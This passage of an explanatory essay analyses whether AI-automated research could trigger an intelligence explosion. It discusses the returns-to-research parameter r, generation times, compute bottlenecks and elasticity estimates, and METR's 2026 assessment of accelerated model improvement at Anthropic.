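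Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and come from different periods. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments. It is more useful for showing that the growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

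Tom Cunningham and colleagues gauge the loop's current strength in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) by multiplying three effects: how much research improves AI technology, how much better technology improves AI's capabilities, and how much better capabilities increase research. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

By their figures, Anthropic would meet this condition if its research became 15 percent more productive when it switched from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point on an index of AI capabilities. A rough calculation from the previous two years of progress puts the actual increase in productivity below that. But they expect the effect to grow, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

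### The time each cycle takes

When r is above 1, the growth equation gives infinite efficiency at a finite date. In the illustration with an r of 1.4, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about five and a half years. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous.

In practice, AI systems improve in steps. Researchers have to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes at least three months, there can be at most four in a year. Each may bring an enormous improvement, but as long as each improvement is finite, the total is too.

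Reaching infinity at a finite date therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period. If the first cycle takes a year and each one takes half as long as the last, they all fit into two years. If the cycles take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so infinity is never reached.

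Generation times can probably fall a long way. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more, but Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms could shorten them. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a laboratory could cut its runs to a third of their length and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version of their simulation in which faster training uses up some of the software gains, and their main conclusions held.

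Ord doubts that the process could continue indefinitely, since each improvement probably requires some minimum amount of time. That seems right, but progress could still become very fast despite this limit. Suppose r is 1.4, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each cycle brings one doubling and takes at least three months. The acceleration would last for seven doublings, or a little over four years. Efficiency would then keep growing sixteenfold a year until something else stopped it.

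Ord notes that few people, if any, expect growth to reach literal infinity. His argument allows for growth that keeps speeding up without reaching it, and he thinks this is the more likely form of an explosion. He also points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, since it would bring a decade of progress every year.

The argument is a stronger objection to the idea that measuring r could settle the dispute. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future path of research, including how far generation times can fall. An r above 1 over the past few years is evidence that automated research would accelerate at first, but it cannot show how long the acceleration would last.

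## Does limited computing power stop the loop, and is AI research speeding up?

AI researchers test ideas mainly by training models, so their progress depends on chips as well as on thought. If a laboratory went from a thousand researchers to a million without adding chips, it would have many more ideas but could run no more training experiments than before, and most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting for results. The growth model behind r leaves out this limit, because in that model, doubling the AI workforce doubles research effort.

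A compute bottleneck occurs when the computing power available for experiments limits the speed of research, however many researchers there are. It is an example of Thorstad's point that one slow component can hold up a whole process. How tight the limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as computing power. The elasticity is high if researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully, and low if every promising idea needs its own large training run.

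### How much could unlimited researchers achieve?

Economists often combine two inputs with the following formula, which here gives them equal weight:

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is research labour, and both start at 1. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and research effort approaches a ceiling that depends only on K.

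Davidson works through the case where ρ is −0.4, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7. Even with unlimited labour, the formula gives a maximum research speed-up of (½)^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times. The table shows how much the result depends on ρ.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up from 10 times the labour | From 1,000 times the labour | From unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
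| 0 | 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Even if software could improve at no more than six times its recent rate, Davidson and Houlden estimate that one year at that rate would bring three years of overall progress. But the pace could not last, because research effort would stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find.

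Davidson thinks the sixfold ceiling is too low. Values like −0.4 come from ordinary industries, where the ratio of workers to equipment changes slowly, and they may not hold for a workforce that grows a thousandfold while its equipment stays the same. Unlimited labour would also mean researchers who are much faster and more skilled than people. They could choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop failing ones early. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments.

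The argument that efficiency gains allow more experiments works only if the experiments can stay the same size. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, and those models grow enough to use up the efficiency gains, the number of tests stays the same. The argument therefore depends largely on whether results from small experiments also hold for large models.

### What the laboratories' spending shows

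Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of four laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 yearly observations run from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. As that happened, the laboratories should have spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power if it can easily replace researchers, and a shrinking share if research needs the two in fixed proportions.

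Computing power took a larger share, and its estimated elasticity of substitution with researchers was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This suggests that the two can easily replace each other, in which case an r above 1 would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

In another version of the model, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models. This reversed the result. Chips had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so quickly that the price of one full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when a necessity becomes more expensive. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean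 that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

With an elasticity below 1, a software intelligence explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could also produce one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. The version with raw computing power uses better data, but if it were right, adding the size of the largest models should not have changed its answer. The full-scale version has a worse problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio that the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption the number of full-scale experiments never changes, although the estimate depends on how that number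 changes. They acknowledge that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". Even the ratio for 2024 is in doubt, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

Ho and Whitfill take a middle position, assuming an elasticity of exactly 1, in the calculation that put all their estimates of r below 1. They give computing power a weight of two-thirds, based on its share of research spending, so research effort is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is computing power and L is labour. If computing power is fixed, doubling the labour raises research effort by only 26 percent, and doubling research effort takes eight times the labour. This cuts r to a third of its original value. Their most favourable estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and an explosion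 would require an original r above 3.

Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller adjustment for fixed computing power, lowering r from 4 to 3. If they had cut r to a third at that step and kept their other adjustments, their final estimate would have been about 0.8 instead of 1.7, before any further decline as software approached its limits. The compute bottleneck is therefore one of the largest sources of disagreement about r.

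Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would do more to resolve this than further analysis of old data. A laboratory could give its researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much past progress came from better data. But testing an algorithm at full scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, an amount few organisations have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests an easier substitute, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

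### How strong is the loop now?

People still do part of the research, so how strong the feedback is now is a separate question from how strong it would be under full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration from a few estimates. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, which implies that each doubling of efficiency takes about one doubling of effort. To sustain the acceleration, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which means each point must raise it by roughly 15 percent.

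The actual gain was probably smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in early 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent per point. The economists think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

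The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. Using the same model, Naam (2026) calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the paper's other figures are right, that shortfall corresponds to a gain of only 1.5 to 3 percent per point. Over 16 points, AI would have made research as a whole 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. This is believable, since engineers tend to overrate their own gains and writing code is only one part of research.

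But fitting past data this way gives an average gain per point, and the next step depends on what the newest models add. If AI helped little over the first ten points and most of the gain came in the last six, the current gain per point is much larger than the average.

The threshold is also very sensitive to how quickly algorithms have been improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a threefold improvement a year, but also lists a tenfold estimate for all the software involved in building a model. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. Another of its listed estimates, 1.5-fold a year for small models, would raise the threshold to over 40 percent. Naam's range of five to ten is too narrow for inputs this uncertain. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR that their calibration was "very loose"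 and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation also leaves out the revenue and investment that better AI brings in, which pay for more chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This loop could ease the compute bottleneck, though more slowly than software can change. But an acceleration may not last, because some parts of the software have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, for example, AI can at most double its speed. Once AI has improved the easy parts, the parts it cannot improve use most of the computing power.

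### Has progress at Anthropic sped up?

One of Naam's reasons for doubt was the lack of any sign of acceleration. About six weeks later, METR published the best evidence so far that progress had accelerated, at least at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

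METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, progress was only 1.4 times as fast.

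METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought that other causes had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. The doubling is therefore an informed estimate by outside experts, partly supported by published test scores. The 80 percent figure depends much more on their judgement.

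Some readers took the assessment as a sign that an explosion was close. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasised that METR had observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is evidence against a tight bottleneck at today's level of automation, but one can go unnoticed while people still do much of the work and the stock of chips keeps growing.

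### Why a speed-up does not show that r is above 1

Cotra's "if" is crucial because wider use of AI can speed up research for a while whatever r is. Suppose r is 0.5, which means each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the one before, and suppose research effort grows just fast enough to double efficiency every year. If AI tools then double research effort overnight, progress is at first twice as fast as before. After six months it is only a third faster than before the tools arrived, and after a year it is 14 percent faster. The speedup fades because the extra research uses up easy discoveries sooner.

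If researchers adopt the tools gradually instead, the faster pace can last as long as adoption keeps adding enough effort. In this example, research effort would have to grow sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold to hold the doubled pace. Adoption can supply that growth for a time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. But a share can't exceed 100%, so that growth has to end. After that, further acceleration has to come from AI systems getting better at research, which means it depends on r again.

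*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same distinction. It defines a recursive gain as one where the next system that a system helps build needs less effort for an equally large advance, or makes a larger advance with the same resources. Progress can speed up in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work than the last, as long as enough extra work goes in.

Estimating r from Anthropic's recent progress requires dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in research effort, including work done by AI. METR's headline figure covers only the pace of improvement, which also includes gains from more computing power. If research effort has grown even faster than progress, r could have fallen during the speed-up.

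METR's result is also compatible with a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself. As a rough check, suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from software, as Davidson and Houlden assume for the field, and that all of AI's contribution went into software. AI would then have sped up software progress about 2.6-fold. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this is a gain of about 6 percent per point, well below the 15 percent threshold. If the speed-up all came in the last six points, the gain is about 17 percent per point, slightly above the threshold, so the conclusion depends on how recent the gains are.

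The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects instead that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress, and that faster progress does not necessarily amount to an intelligence explosion. He says software companies where AI writes nearly all the code release products only moderately faster, because people still handle the work that is hard to specify. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while progress only doubled. Still, a doubling is a large effect, and although Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck, AI may yet learn the tasks they now handle.

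Counting discoveries would not measure r either, because a count leaves out the effort behind them. If AI systems quickly solved many old problems that had defeated mathematicians, this would show that a new kind of researcher could make discoveries that people could not, but fishing out could still be continuing, because AI can use up the stock of old problems. Evidence from AI research itself is more relevant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that people have often noticed AI agents quickly running into diminishing returns when they optimise algorithms on their own, though most of this evidence is informal.
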